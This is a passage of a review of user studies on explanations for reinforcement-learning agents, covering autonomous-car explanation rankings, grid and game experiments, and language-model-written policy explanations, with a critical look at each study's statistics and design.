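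The same rule worked against V in its comparisons with R and T, but V still did better than both. Random ranking would have put V above the better R-type entry only one time in three. The disadvantage was probably smaller than that suggests, because the explanations from Khan and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues ranked so low that they would seldom have been the better entry of their type. F gained the most from having two entries, since its second entry was the most popular of the three rivals.

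Together, the two orderings are good evidence that people preferred future conditions to rewards and probabilities in these clips. They do not show whether people preferred future conditions to present facts.

### How certain the differences are

The researchers compared each pair of explanations with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the places participants gave one explanation tend to be higher than those they gave the other. It gives a p-value, the chance of finding a difference at least as large if no real difference existed. Researchers often accept a p-value below 0.05, but with 21 comparisons that limit would produce about one false finding on average. Nashed and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of comparisons.

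Their article gives the starting limit as 0.5, which would mean accepting results that chance alone could produce up to half the time. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.05, because dividing 0.05 by 21 gives the article's corrected limit of 0.0024, while dividing 0.5 by 21 would give 0.024. The same misprint appears in the 2022 report and in a short 2023 conference version by Nashed and Goldman. It doesn't affect the results, since the researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for their order of methods and 0.00001 for their order of types.

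A more serious problem is that the Mann-Whitney test assumes independent observations, such as ratings from two separate groups of people. Here each participant ranked all seven explanations three times. The positions within a ranking depend on each other, since only one explanation can be first. A participant's three rankings are also likely to be similar. Someone who dislikes numbers will probably rank the T-type explanations low after every clip, so their three rankings contain less information than rankings from three different people.

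If the researchers entered all 567 rankings as separate observations, the p-values are too small. In the worst case, with every participant giving the same order all three times, a reported p-value of 0.0001 would rise to roughly 0.04 after allowing for both problems, well above the corrected significance threshold of 0.0024. The actual p-values may be far below 0.0001, in which case the differences would still be significant. Because the researchers give only an upper limit, readers can't tell which differences in the order would remain significant. The large ones, such as the difference between the V-type explanation and Wang and colleagues', are the most likely to.

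A test for repeated measurements would suit this design better. For example, the researchers could count how many of the three clips each participant ranked the V-type explanation above the R-type one for, and then test those counts across the 189 people. They could also fit a model that estimates how likely each explanation is to be chosen first from any group of alternatives. Either method would use participants' direct comparisons of the explanations, which the Mann-Whitney test does not.

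The ties mean that the test found no difference, which doesn't show that people liked the two explanations equally. With 567 independent places for each explanation, one would have to come out ahead in about 55 per cent of comparisons for the result to pass the corrected limit, and with 189, in about 59 per cent. The test could therefore have missed a modest preference for present facts over future conditions, or the reverse.

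The p-values also don't show how strong the preferences are. With hundreds of rankings, even a small difference can have a very low p-value. Nashed and colleagues use colours on a chart to show the share of comparisons each explanation won, but they don't give those shares as numbers or report average ranks. A p-value below 0.0001 is compatible with V-type explanations beating R-type ones 58% of the time or 85% of the time, and a designer deciding whether to spend money on V-type explanations would want to know which.

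### Length, wording and a small set of sentences

The explanations differed in length and number of reasons as well as in the information they cited. Elizalde and colleagues' sentence explaining the car's move to the right has 15 words and gives one reason. The framework's F-type sentence has 33 words and gives three reasons, including that "the estimated time to collision in the left lane was 2 seconds".

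A participant who put the longer sentence first may have liked its causal reasons, or may have preferred three reasons to one. The researchers think the shorter sentence left out relevant information, and in this example they are clearly right. But the study didn't match explanations by length or number of reasons. A fairer test of the method for choosing reasons would have both programs give their best three. If Elizalde and colleagues' method had added two irrelevant facts, people might have disliked its explanation even more, and that result would support the framework in a way the present comparison doesn't.

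Length also affects the comparison between types. The number of reasons in an explanation depends on how many the program finds and how many the designer allows. If the V-type explanations gave more reasons than the R-type ones, that could account for part of their lead. The researchers also wrote the phrase for each reason, and some kinds of information are harder to put into everyday words. Most people know what an empty lane is, but few passengers have had reason to think about a reward, which is a quantity inside the car's program. The low rankings of rewards and probabilities may therefore partly reflect awkward phrasing.

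The example also makes the distinction between F-type and V-type explanations less clear. Time to collision is a present state factor, because the car can calculate it from its current gap and speed, but it also warns a passenger about what will happen if the car stays where it is. The framework's popular F-type explanation therefore gave participants information about the future. This may help explain why it tied with the V-type explanation, although the study has no F-type explanation without such a factor to compare it with.

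The study also used few sentences, a problem that more participants would not have solved. Three clips with seven explanations each give 21 sentences, and only three of these were V-type. The 189 participants provide good evidence about how people rank those particular sentences, but weaker evidence about V-type explanations in general, since a different manoeuvre might have produced a vague future condition or an especially useful present fact. If one of the three V-type sentences happened to be unusually clear, every participant would have seen it. Using thirty manoeuvres and showing each participant a random three would have tested the types much better without taking more of any participant's time.

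### Passengers and drivers

In the second study, Nashed and colleagues tested whether people's reactions depend on their role. They told one group that they were passengers who could not control the car, communicate with it or intervene. They told the other group that they were drivers. The car was driving itself, but these participants could press a key to signal that they wanted to take over. The researchers expected the two groups to want different information, because only a driver has to decide whether to act.

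The study used only the framework's explanations, paired with driving scenarios in 12 combinations. Each participant saw eight of the 12, chosen at random, one at a time. After each one, they rated on a 5-point scale how the explanation affected their trust in the car and their understanding of it, and how necessary the explanation was given what was happening. The survey software balanced the combinations so that each appeared about 133 times.

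Nashed and colleagues then pooled the three kinds of rating and compared passengers with drivers separately for each type of explanation. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of each group that gave each rating or a lower one, and measures the largest gap between the two shares. Because they tested four types of explanation, the corrected significance threshold was 0.0125.

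Passengers' and drivers' ratings differed significantly only for V-type explanations (p = 0.0053). R-type explanations came next (p = 0.060), and the researchers draw no conclusion from that result. They plot both groups' ratings but don't say in their discussion which group rated V-type explanations more highly. A significant result doesn't necessarily mean that one group's average was higher, since the groups could also differ because one gave more extreme ratings in both directions.

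The gap was probably small. If half the participants had each role, a p-value of 0.0053 corresponds to a difference of at most about 10 percentage points between the two groups. The R-type result corresponds to about 8 points. Only the first result passed the significance threshold, but the two gaps are so close that the study gives no good reason to think V-type explanations depend on a person's role more than R-type ones do. Supporting that claim would require a test of the difference between the two gaps, and the study doesn't report one.

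Pooling the ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One person's ratings of trust, understanding and necessity for the same explanation tend to be correlated (about 0.6 on average for V-type explanations), so they are not three independent observations. Roughly, three ratings with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, which would raise the p-value from 0.0053 to about 0.14. However, the test was designed for continuous measurements and tends to give p-values that are too high on a 5-point scale. The role difference is best treated as a hypothesis for another study to test.

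Nashed and colleagues suggest a reason why it might be real. Psychologists distinguish between agents that people recognize by their actions alone and agents that can also communicate their intentions. A sentence about where the car is heading sounds more like a statement of intention than a sentence about an empty lane does. Someone who may have to take the wheel might react to a stated intention differently from someone who can only watch. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis for future work and leave open whether drivers pay more attention to such sentences or interpret them differently, though they suspect the difference is mainly in interpretation.

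The result matters for the ranking study even as a hypothesis, because participants in that study were asked what would help "someone" and weren't divided by role. If drivers and passengers value future conditions differently, the tie for first place could be an average of two groups with different preferences. But the second study can't confirm or contradict the ranking itself, because its tests compare the two roles within one type of explanation and don't compare ratings between types.

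The researchers also asked the drivers whether they would take control of the car after seeing each explanation. F-type explanations led to the lowest share of takeover requests in every scenario. R-type explanations seemed to lead to the highest. The share for T-type and V-type explanations depended on the scenario.

Present facts and future conditions tied for first in the ranking, but here present facts reassured the drivers consistently, while future conditions did so only in some situations. This is probably because a V-type sentence can raise doubts as well as settle them. A driver told that the car is slowing down because it will soon be close behind another vehicle may decide not to wait to see what happens.

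Fewer takeover requests are not necessarily better. If a car is about to make a mistake, a good explanation should prompt the driver to step in, and a reassuring one would be dangerous. Nashed and colleagues asked people what they would do but didn't check whether taking over would have been the right decision. Their results therefore show which explanations reassured people, but not whether people were right to be reassured.

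### Trust, understanding and necessity

The most common answer across all the questions was "somewhat agree". Participants generally thought the explanations increased their trust and understanding, and felt a mild need for them. The table gives the correlations between the three ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings always rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation.

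| Ratings included | Trust and understanding | Trust and necessity | Understanding and necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-type | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| R-type | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| T-type | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| V-type | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| All types | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Drivers, all types | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Passengers, all types | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Nashed and colleagues predicted that people would distinguish between trust, understanding and necessity, and they conclude that people did. They argue that the ratings are related but don't increase at the same rate. An explanation can improve understanding without seeming necessary, and it can improve understanding more than it improves trust. For example, if a car brakes for a red light, most passengers would understand the explanation "because the light is red" but think it unnecessary.

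This conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything, which would also produce correlations of about 0.7. The differing rates are weak evidence against this. When two ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.69, the line that best predicts one from the other has a slope of 0.69, even if both ratings are only noisy measures of the same general liking. A stronger test would use an explanation designed to change only one rating, such as an accurate explanation of the red light.

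The lowest correlation for any combination of role and type was 0.50, between trust and necessity when drivers read V-type explanations. Nearly all of these drivers gave neutral or mildly positive answers. Correlations tend to be low when most answers are in a narrow range, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that trust and necessity are less closely related for this type.

The highest correlation was 0.77, between trust and understanding when drivers read T-type explanations. Roughly equal shares of people strongly agreed and strongly disagreed that these explanations had helped, and almost nobody was neutral. An average rank would hide a split between people who find probabilities very useful and people who find them useless. The framework's T-type explanation came joint fourth in the first study, but a sizeable minority of passengers might still choose to hear the probabilities if a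 car offered the option.

The mild answers about V-type explanations suggest that drivers found them acceptable but were not enthusiastic. This is consistent with a high ranking, because an explanation that nobody minds can rank above one that half the participants love and half reject.

### Other people, other machines and repeated use

Neither study found that preferences varied with gender, age, use of technology or how often people drove. The researchers also used several statistical methods to look for groups of participants with distinctive preferences, and found none. They say this should give practitioners confidence that the results "will hold in many settings".

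The claim goes beyond the evidence. Failing to find differences among 189 people doesn't rule them out, particularly in small groups. Five per cent of 189 is about nine people, enough to reveal only a very large difference. All the participants also spoke fluent English, lived in North America and took part in online research.

Another study by one of the same researchers did find differences between groups. Goldman described it at the 2024 seminar, and Baier and colleagues include her summary. More than 800 people experienced simulated automated driving with computer-generated notifications. The notifications contained three types of information, which she calls "Plan-next, Contrastive, and Value", and appeared on three schedules. They could increase people's understanding and trust, but age, gender and experience with driver-assistance systems could affect the results. Understanding and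 trust rose significantly among users over 60 who had a neutral or positive attitude beforehand and had used automated driving features.

Goldman's summary doesn't compare the three types of information with each other, so it doesn't show whether people prefer the Value notifications. It does suggest that a sample four times as large can reveal differences that a smaller one misses. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Goldman measured changes in trust and understanding, while the ranking study measured preferences among the types.

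The ranking may apply only to cars, even if it holds for all people. F-type explanations depend on listeners knowing why the facts matter, as most adults do with driving. With an unfamiliar robot, people might find it more useful to hear where it is heading or what it is trying to achieve. Frequent and infrequent drivers had similar preferences, which counts slightly against this idea, but even people who never drive have spent years watching others do it. Repeating the ranking task with a machine that participants had never seen would test the idea.

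The researchers acknowledge that self-reported trust is an imperfect measure of trust, and that participants may have meant different things by the word. They also acknowledge that the simulator was not very realistic, so it may have missed effects that appear only when people feel they are really in a moving car. Some laboratories have a more immersive simulator, but bringing in a similar number of people would have cost too much.

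Nashed and colleagues also point out that their participants didn't use the car repeatedly, although trust usually develops over time. This could matter especially for V-type explanations. A passenger can check "because the left lane is empty" by looking out of the window, but has to wait to find out whether "because the road ahead will be clear" was right. In the invented example, the car would brake hard one time in ten after giving that second reason. Someone who reads the reason only once, after a short clip, doesn't have to decide whether to believe it the next time.

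## Studies in which people chose between two explanations

In five studies, people compared two explanations at a time. This design can isolate the effect of a single difference if the explanations are otherwise alike. The studies used grids and simple games, and in most of them the researchers compared their own new method with a plainer alternative.

### One action or the whole strategy

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) designed a method for answering contrastive questions, which ask why an agent does one thing and not another. Their agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. It works with coordinates and numerical rewards, which would mean little to most users, so the designer trains small programs to recognize concepts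 such as "next to a forest" and to predict outcomes such as reaching the goal. The designer also marks each outcome as good or bad.

1. The user asks why the agent goes up and then right, when it could go right until it reaches a wall and then go up.
2. The program builds a policy for the user's alternative by adding a bonus to the action values: Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a). Here Q_t is the agent's learned value, Q_I is the bonus for the actions in the question, and Q_f is the result.
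3. It simulates both policies for a set number of steps, usually taking the most probable next state each time.
4. It translates the two paths into concepts and outcomes, drops whatever they have in common, and puts the rest into a standard sentence.

In the invented lane-change example, the two action values differ by 1.25, so a bonus of more than 1.25 for staying would produce a car that stays behind the truck. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the present state, so this car would still overtake a truck it met much later. The user would learn that the actual policy leads to a clear road and the alternative to a slow drive. If both led to a clear road, the explanation wouldn't include it, whereas the future-state search in the car experiment could still find it. Following only the most probable path would hide the one-in-ten chance of hard braking.

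Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations and asked which one helped them more to understand the agent. The explanations described the consequences of either the next action or the whole strategy, and listed either every consequence or only the differences from the second-best option. When asked which properties had guided their choices, participants said they favoured explanations that dealt with strategy and gave plenty of information.

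This evidence comes from people's accounts of their choices, which can differ from what influenced them. The two favoured properties also tend to occur together, because an explanation of a whole route usually contains more information than an explanation of one step. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next action in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so participants may have found an explanation of it trivial. People who see an agent make a baffling move might well want that move explained first.

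Every explanation in this study, including those of the whole strategy, described the expected consequences of one action or many rather than stating a policy rule. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for value-function-based explanations that put expected outcomes into words, but it isn't evidence that people prefer them to another kind, because participants were offered no other kind.

### Costs with and without a reason

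Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, also start from an alternative that the user proposes. They used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Their program explains either that the user's plan would fail or that it would cost more than the agent's. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so in these games, where chance plays no part, a plan's total cost is the negative of its undiscounted value.

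If the plan fails, the program looks for an unmet precondition, something that must be true before an action is possible. It lists the concepts that were absent when the action failed, samples nearby states in which the same action works, and rules out any concept that is absent from one of them. When a character walks into the skull, the remaining concept is that there must be no skull on the left. If the plan works but costs too much, the program finds the lowest cost it has seen for an action when a given concept is present. In one version of Sokoban, pushing the box costs 1 when a switch is on and 10 when it is off, so the program can report that a push with the switch off costs at least 10.

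For the failed plans, 19 of 20 participants chose the explanation that named the unmet precondition. The alternative named only the failed action and the state in which it failed. It gave no reason for the failure, so this result mainly shows that people want a reason.

The result for costs is more relevant to value functions. One explanation listed the exact cost of every action in the user's plan, while the other linked the costs to concepts. According to the article's appendix, 14 of 20 participants chose the explanation with concepts, but its main results table gives 16. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for 16 to 4. The published p-value of 0.03 matches neither count. The p-value for the precondition result, 0.00000001, can't be right either, because with 20 participants it couldn't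 be lower than about 0.000001, even if they all chose the same explanation. Recalculating it gives about 0.00004, which is still strong evidence of a preference.

Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate of how many people prefer an explanation. A count of 14 out of 20 is compatible with 46 to 88 per cent of similar people choosing the explanation with concepts. The 20 answers covered two versions of Sokoban, ten for each, and all the participants were students.

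The explanation with concepts also contained numbers, so if the preference is real, participants preferred numbers with a reason to numbers alone. This fits the earlier example of the robot and the stairs, in which a higher expected utility gave the user nothing to act on. However, participants saw the costs of individual steps, not action values. Someone who found a list of step costs unhelpful might like a single total even less, or might welcome having only two numbers to compare.

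The preferred explanations were also longer. Sreedharan and colleagues had wondered whether people would find the extra information unnecessary, but most evidently didn't. Participants rated the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for completeness in the precondition case and 3.2 in the cost case. The few who commented generally wanted to know more about how the game worked, such as which actions would have been possible.

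### Diagrams and text

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, an interface that lets people with no training in reinforcement learning question an agent. It is the only system in these five studies that displays values directly.

One of its panels gives an overview of state values. It lists the states in order of criticality, which measures how much the choice of action matters:

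C(s) = max over actions a of Q(s,a) − average over actions a of Q(s,a)

In the lane-change example, the average of 6.65 and 5.40 is 6.025, so the criticality is 0.625. If both actions were worth the same, it would be zero. A coloured box beside each state labels its value on a scale from very low to very high, with darker red for higher values. The user can select a group of states and open them in another panel. There, each state has a row of boxes, one for each action, coloured by action value. Pointing at a box shows the action's value as a number.

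PolicyExplainer answers the user's questions with policy rules, not with these values. It gets the rules by training a decision tree, a branching series of checks on the state, to reproduce the agent's policy. When the user asks why the agent took an action, the program follows the tree and draws the conditions that led to the action as a flow chart. For a "why not" question, it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action and shows both sets of conditions. For a "when" question, it shows the conditions that most often lead to the action.

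Mishra and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented user and a robot that collects boxes. The robot has room for two boxes but carries only one at a time. The action values show that picking up a second box is worth slightly less than moving on, which puzzles the user, who expected the opposite. The "when" answer shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. This rule describes the habit behind the lower value, but neither answer explains why training produced the habit.

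Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer, which explains visually, with a text interface. The text interface used a method by Hayes and Shah (2017) that lists every condition that applies to a question. Participants used both interfaces to question an agent driving a simulated taxi, and all ten preferred the visual explanations. Several had given up on the text, and one said it was "hard and made no sense". The study compared short diagrams with long sentences, and shorter sentences might have done much better. The researchers built both interfaces, and participants who knew which one was new may have wanted to be encouraging.

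After the comparison, participants explored PolicyExplainer freely and talked about what they saw. Four found the action values intuitive for certain actions. One worked out that a wasted move was worth slightly less than the best move because the taxi would need an extra step. Two liked the states being ordered by criticality. All ten found it helpful to see pictures of the states and the agent's route, and a label for its current subgoal. The pictures therefore had wider appeal than the value displays, though participants who didn't mention the values may simply have had other things to talk about.

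Mishra and colleagues also showed three HIV researchers the system, applied to an agent that recommends drug treatments. One researcher suggested replacing the action values with confidence values. Confidence values would be more familiar to a doctor, but they would not show how much better one drug is than another. An agent can be almost certain that one drug is better even when the difference is tiny.

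It is unclear whether the value displays caused the unanimous preference for PolicyExplainer. Both interfaces explained the policy with rules, but only PolicyExplainer also had panels showing values. Participants could consult those panels during the comparison, so the values may have helped, but so may the flow charts, the pictures or the brevity. Comparing PolicyExplainer with a copy that lacked the value panels would have shown whether the panels affected the preference.

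### Explanations written by a language model

Two studies by one research group used a large language model to write explanations from an agent's policy. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) developed it and tested it again. The method assumes that the agent's rewards are unknown and uses only its states and actions, so the explanations do not draw on a value function.

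The agents work in a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. In some runs the agents explore every room before helping anyone, in others they deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and in others they follow a fixed route and ignore both. To explain a move, the researchers:

1. train a decision tree to imitate the agent, which it did correctly between 83 and 100 per cent of the time in this game
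2. follow the tree's checks for the present state from top to bottom, which gives the decision path
3. turn each check into a plain statement, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble"
4. give the language model these statements, the agent's action, a description of the game and some sample explanations, and ask it to explain the action.

One of the samples has 32 statements, most about rooms with no rubble or no engineer. The explanation that follows reduces them to a sentence or two, in which the engineer moves east because there is rubble further along and it seems to be looking for rubble to remove. Although this explanation comes entirely from the policy, it shows where the agent is heading, much as a V-type explanation would.

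In the 2023 study, 40 people gave 1,106 answers about which of two explanations was more helpful, and they could call the two equal. They preferred the path-based explanations to a template version that only listed the statements, and to explanations that the language model had written from examples of the agent's states and actions, without the tree. They did not prefer explanations by a human expert to the path-based ones. In a smaller test with ten people, Zhang and colleagues added a chat window for follow-up questions. Participants found the chat window useful when the agent unexpectedly explored first, but not when it went straight for the rubble and victims.

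The 2025 study repeated the three comparisons with 29 people, mostly university students. Participants marked any errors in the two explanations, then rated their preference on a five-point scale. In the table, r is an effect size, calculated by dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of answers. Zero means no preference, and a positive value means a preference for the path-based explanation. The maximum for these samples is about 0.87.

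| Path-based explanation compared with | Answers | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template listing the path | 81 | +0.709 | Path-based preferred |
| Explanation from states and actions only | 81 | +0.061 | No significant difference |
| Human expert's explanation | 74 | −0.405 | Human preferred |

The path-based and template explanations are the best-matched pair in this section because both come from the same checks. Both studies found that people strongly preferred the version in which the language model had picked out what mattered and suggested a purpose, so this is the most reliable of the three results. The other two results changed between 2023 and 2025. Because each person answered several times, a modest preference could easily appear in one sample but not another.

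The tie with the state-only explanations is surprising because those explanations were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand the explanations of moves that could have suited either exploring or rescuing. When the agent was exploring, the path-based explanations identified its strategy 90 per cent of the time and the state-only ones never did. Without the tree, the language model treated any agent in a rescue game as going straight to the rescue.

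Participants could see what the agent did next, so they had a chance to notice such mistakes. In interviews, some admitted that a state-only explanation didn't match the agent's strategy, but said they had still liked it at least as much as the path-based one because it could be true of an agent with a different policy. In every study described here, people can therefore choose an explanation that is plausible but describes the wrong agent. Participants predicted the agent's next move better with path-based explanations than with state-only ones, even though the path-based ones were no more popular.

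Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that people cannot reliably detect false statements in explanations. Whether participants reported an error was not significantly related to whether the explanation contained one. But the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of a participant reporting an error could have been anywhere from about a quarter as high to ten times as high when the explanation contained one as when it did not. The interviews are better evidence because they show people accepting an explanation after recognizing the mismatch.

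### Which pairs people actually compared

The table lists what each study put side by side.

| Study | First option | Second option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Expected consequences of the whole strategy | Expected consequences of one action | First, by participants' own account |
| Sreedharan and colleagues, failed plans | The unmet precondition | The action that failed | First, 19 of 20 |
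| Sreedharan and colleagues, costly plans | Costs linked to concepts | Exact cost of each action | First, 14 or 16 of 20 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Policy rules as diagrams, with value displays nearby | Policy rules as text | First, 10 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Language-model explanation from the decision path | Template, state-only or human explanation | First over template and state-only |
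| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Language-model explanation from the decision path | Template, state-only or human explanation | First over template; human over first |

None of the five studies asked people to choose between a value-based explanation and a policy-based one. Both explanations gave expected consequences in the study by Van der Waa and colleagues, and policy rules in the study by Mishra and colleagues. Sreedharan and colleagues compared different facts about the game, and the two language-model studies didn't include values. The seven-way ranking in the car experiment didn't compare value-based and policy-based explanations either, because it included future conditions but no policy rule.

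In the lane-change example, the missing comparison would be between the V-type sentence about the clear road and the policy rule about slow vehicles. The two would need to be similar in length and in how much they reveal about the agent's purpose. It is hard to match how much they reveal if a language model writes them, because it may add a destination to the policy rule, and participants would then see a future state in both explanations.

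## Studies in which people rated explanations

Four groups of researchers asked people to rate explanations of an agent's decisions, usually one at a time. Two of the groups included an explanation consisting of little more than the agent's values, which none of the paired comparisons did.

### Named dangers and bare values

Alabdulkarim and colleagues came closest to testing raw values against values put into words. Their worded explanations, which they call experiential explanations, come from the extra models trained for each source of reward. These models, called influence predictors, learn by this rule:

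U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max over actions a′ of U_c(s′, a′)

Here c is the source, r_c is the reward from c on the step from s to s′, and U_c is the influence of c. During training, the program copies each of the agent's steps into a separate memory for each predictor, with the rewards from all other sources set to zero. The predictors learn from these copies but never choose an action, so they don't interfere with the agent's learning.

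Suppose the stairs carry a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The influence of the stairs is then 1 for a step onto them, 0.9 for the step before that and 0.81 for the one before that. Because of the "max", these figures are calculated as if the robot takes the shortest route to the stairs, so even a careful robot that will never fall can have a high influence beside them. The influence therefore measures how close a danger is, and an explanation based on it doesn't mean that the robot will have an accident.

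The predictors also do not always identify the action the agent chooses. The action with the highest total of positive minus negative influences matched the agent's own action 72 per cent of the time, rising to 83 per cent in states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1.

In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes in the grid were dangerous, but the researchers didn't say which. After each of three predictions, participants saw what the agent had done, with one of three kinds of explanation or no explanation. The first prediction was always wrong, because the program chose which shape was dangerous only after the participant had answered. That shape stayed dangerous in the second and third rounds, so participants could use what they had learned.

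One group read sentences saying that a route "will pass through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles". Another saw the heat map of the agent's action values. A third read the average value along each route, for example 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down, with a note that higher values were better. The last group saw only the agent's choice. The group sizes in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

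| Explanation | People | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct | Described it as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| Heat map of values | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| Average values | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% | 48% |
| None | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% | – |

Someone guessing at random would get both predictions right a quarter of the time, so people given no explanation had evidently learned something from watching. People given experiential explanations predicted best, but only their lead over the group with no explanation was statistically significant. Eighteen of them got both predictions right, compared with 14 of the 21 who saw average values, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 28 per cent of the time.

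Participants then rated their explanations on 5-point scales. Experiential explanations had the highest average rating for every quality except trust. They scored 4.38 for being understandable, compared with 3.28 for the average values and 3.00 for the heat map. They also scored 3.71 for being satisfying and 3.62 for seeming complete, compared with 2.63 and 2.42 for the heat map. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report no other significant differences, so experiential explanations significantly outscored the average values on only one of the seven qualities, being understandable.

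The last column of the table comes from participants' written comments, which the researchers sorted by hand. The researchers describe experiential explanations as nine times more likely to be found useful than heat maps and four times more likely than average values. These figures are ratios of odds, and the shares of people who found the explanations useful differ by factors of about 2.6 and 1.7. In explaining their predictions, 71 per cent of the people who read experiential explanations used the kind of information that the sentences contained, compared with 28 per cent for average values and 21 per cent for heat maps. People who saw average values relied heavily on what the agent had done before, much like those who saw no explanation.

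These results favour the sentences, but the sentences also contained more information. Participants needed to learn which shape was dangerous. Only the experiential explanations named it, and a pair of averages could not have conveyed it, however clearly they were presented.

The averages were also a poor example of a value display. Under the rewards that the researchers describe, no route could be worth more than 1, so the figures must be on some other scale. Participants couldn't tell whether a gap of 0.18 was large. The figures were also averaged along the whole route, whereas the agent's choice depends on what it expects from each action at the junction.

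Two more groups of participants would have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the content. One could have read a sentence that named no danger, such as "the agent expects a better result from going up". The other could have seen numbers labelled by source, such as the influence of the blue shapes on each route. The researchers later built 15 predictors for a more complicated game similar to Minecraft, but for that game they report only how well the predictors matched the agent's values. It is therefore unknown whether people would still like the sentences when an agent has so many sources of reward.

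### Action values turned into chances of success

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, gave people a number either way but changed what it measured. A robot justified its action by citing either the action value or the probability that it would complete its task. One way to get the probability is to calculate it from the action value:

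P = ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

R is the total reward for finishing the task. The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. If R is 1, an action value of 0.621 becomes 89.7 per cent. Dividing by R removes the arbitrary scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 would not change the percentage.

The result is only loosely a probability. Suppose a robot always reaches its goal, earns a reward of 1 for doing so and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward is ten steps away, the action value is about 0.35. The formula converts this to 77 per cent instead of 100 only because the reward is distant.

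Other methods estimate the chance of success more directly. A program can record the agent's steps and calculate what share belonged to successful attempts. It can also learn the probability the way an agent learns action values, with a reward of 1 for success and no discount. The learned probability is itself a value function, but in a unit people already know.

The trial used figures from the formula and from recorded steps. Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded the roughly one in five who finished in under five minutes. The remaining 183 each judged eight robot actions: two on a grid-shaped island, two in a set of simulated rooms, two by an arm that sorts coloured objects and two by a real robot on film. Each action came with one of two kinds of explanation, chosen at random. A participant might read that the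 robot moved right because doing so had "a Q-value of 0.621", or because it had "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table". Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 0 to 10.

Half of the explanations answered a plain "why" question. The other half answered a contrastive question and gave figures for both actions. The table shows average ratings from the 84 people who rated their machine-learning expertise 0 to 2 out of 10, and from the 22 who rated it 8 to 10.

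| Participants and question | Action value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, "why" | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Non-experts, "why not" | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Non-experts, all | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Experts, "why" | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts, "why not" | 7.26 | 8.15 |
| Experts, all | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Cruz and colleagues tested whether the ratings for each kind of explanation differed from the midpoint of 5, but the relevant test would compare the two kinds with each other. This hardly matters for non-experts, because a gap of 5.62 points is far too large to be chance. The experts' gap of about one point is less certain to be real.

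Non-experts in the trial clearly found the sentences with action values useless. But the researchers' outline of the survey mentions an introduction to the robot's goal and possible actions, and no definition of a Q-value. Someone who doesn't know the term learns almost nothing from "it has a Q-value of 0.621". The self-rated experts gave the same sentences 7.33, which suggests that the non-experts' low ratings were mostly due to unfamiliarity. Unlike the others, the probability sentences also named the goal, such as reaching the table. Most participants would have seen both kinds among their eight explanations, which probably made the action-value sentences look worse.

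Cruz and three co-authors had earlier tried similar sentences as a proof of concept in *Explainable robotic systems* (2020). In one pair, one sentence gave a Q-value of 1 and the other a probability of 100 per cent, and they suggested that users might sometimes understand either. In the larger trial, participants rated even a Q-value of 1 significantly below the midpoint.

### Advice about university courses

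Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, also put expected outcomes into sentences with numbers, but for people with a personal interest in the decision. Their program recommends pairs of courses to computer science students at the University of Waterloo, using the records of 14,000 undergraduates. It justifies each recommendation by stating how often the student can expect to reach rewarded situations, in the fewest statements that prove the recommendation is best. In one example, taking two courses leads to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", and no other choice leads there more often.

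The researchers showed 37 students five recommendations, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisers. This produced 111 judgements of the program's explanations:

- In 59 per cent, the student understood the explanation without further information.
- In 76 per cent, the student believed it was accurate.
- In 71 per cent, it had provided extra information that helped with the decision.
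- In 69 per cent, the student wanted information beyond what it contained.

Students initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine cases. Most of the other disagreements were about things the program didn't consider, such as a student's interests or career plans, so no explanation of its reasoning could have resolved them.

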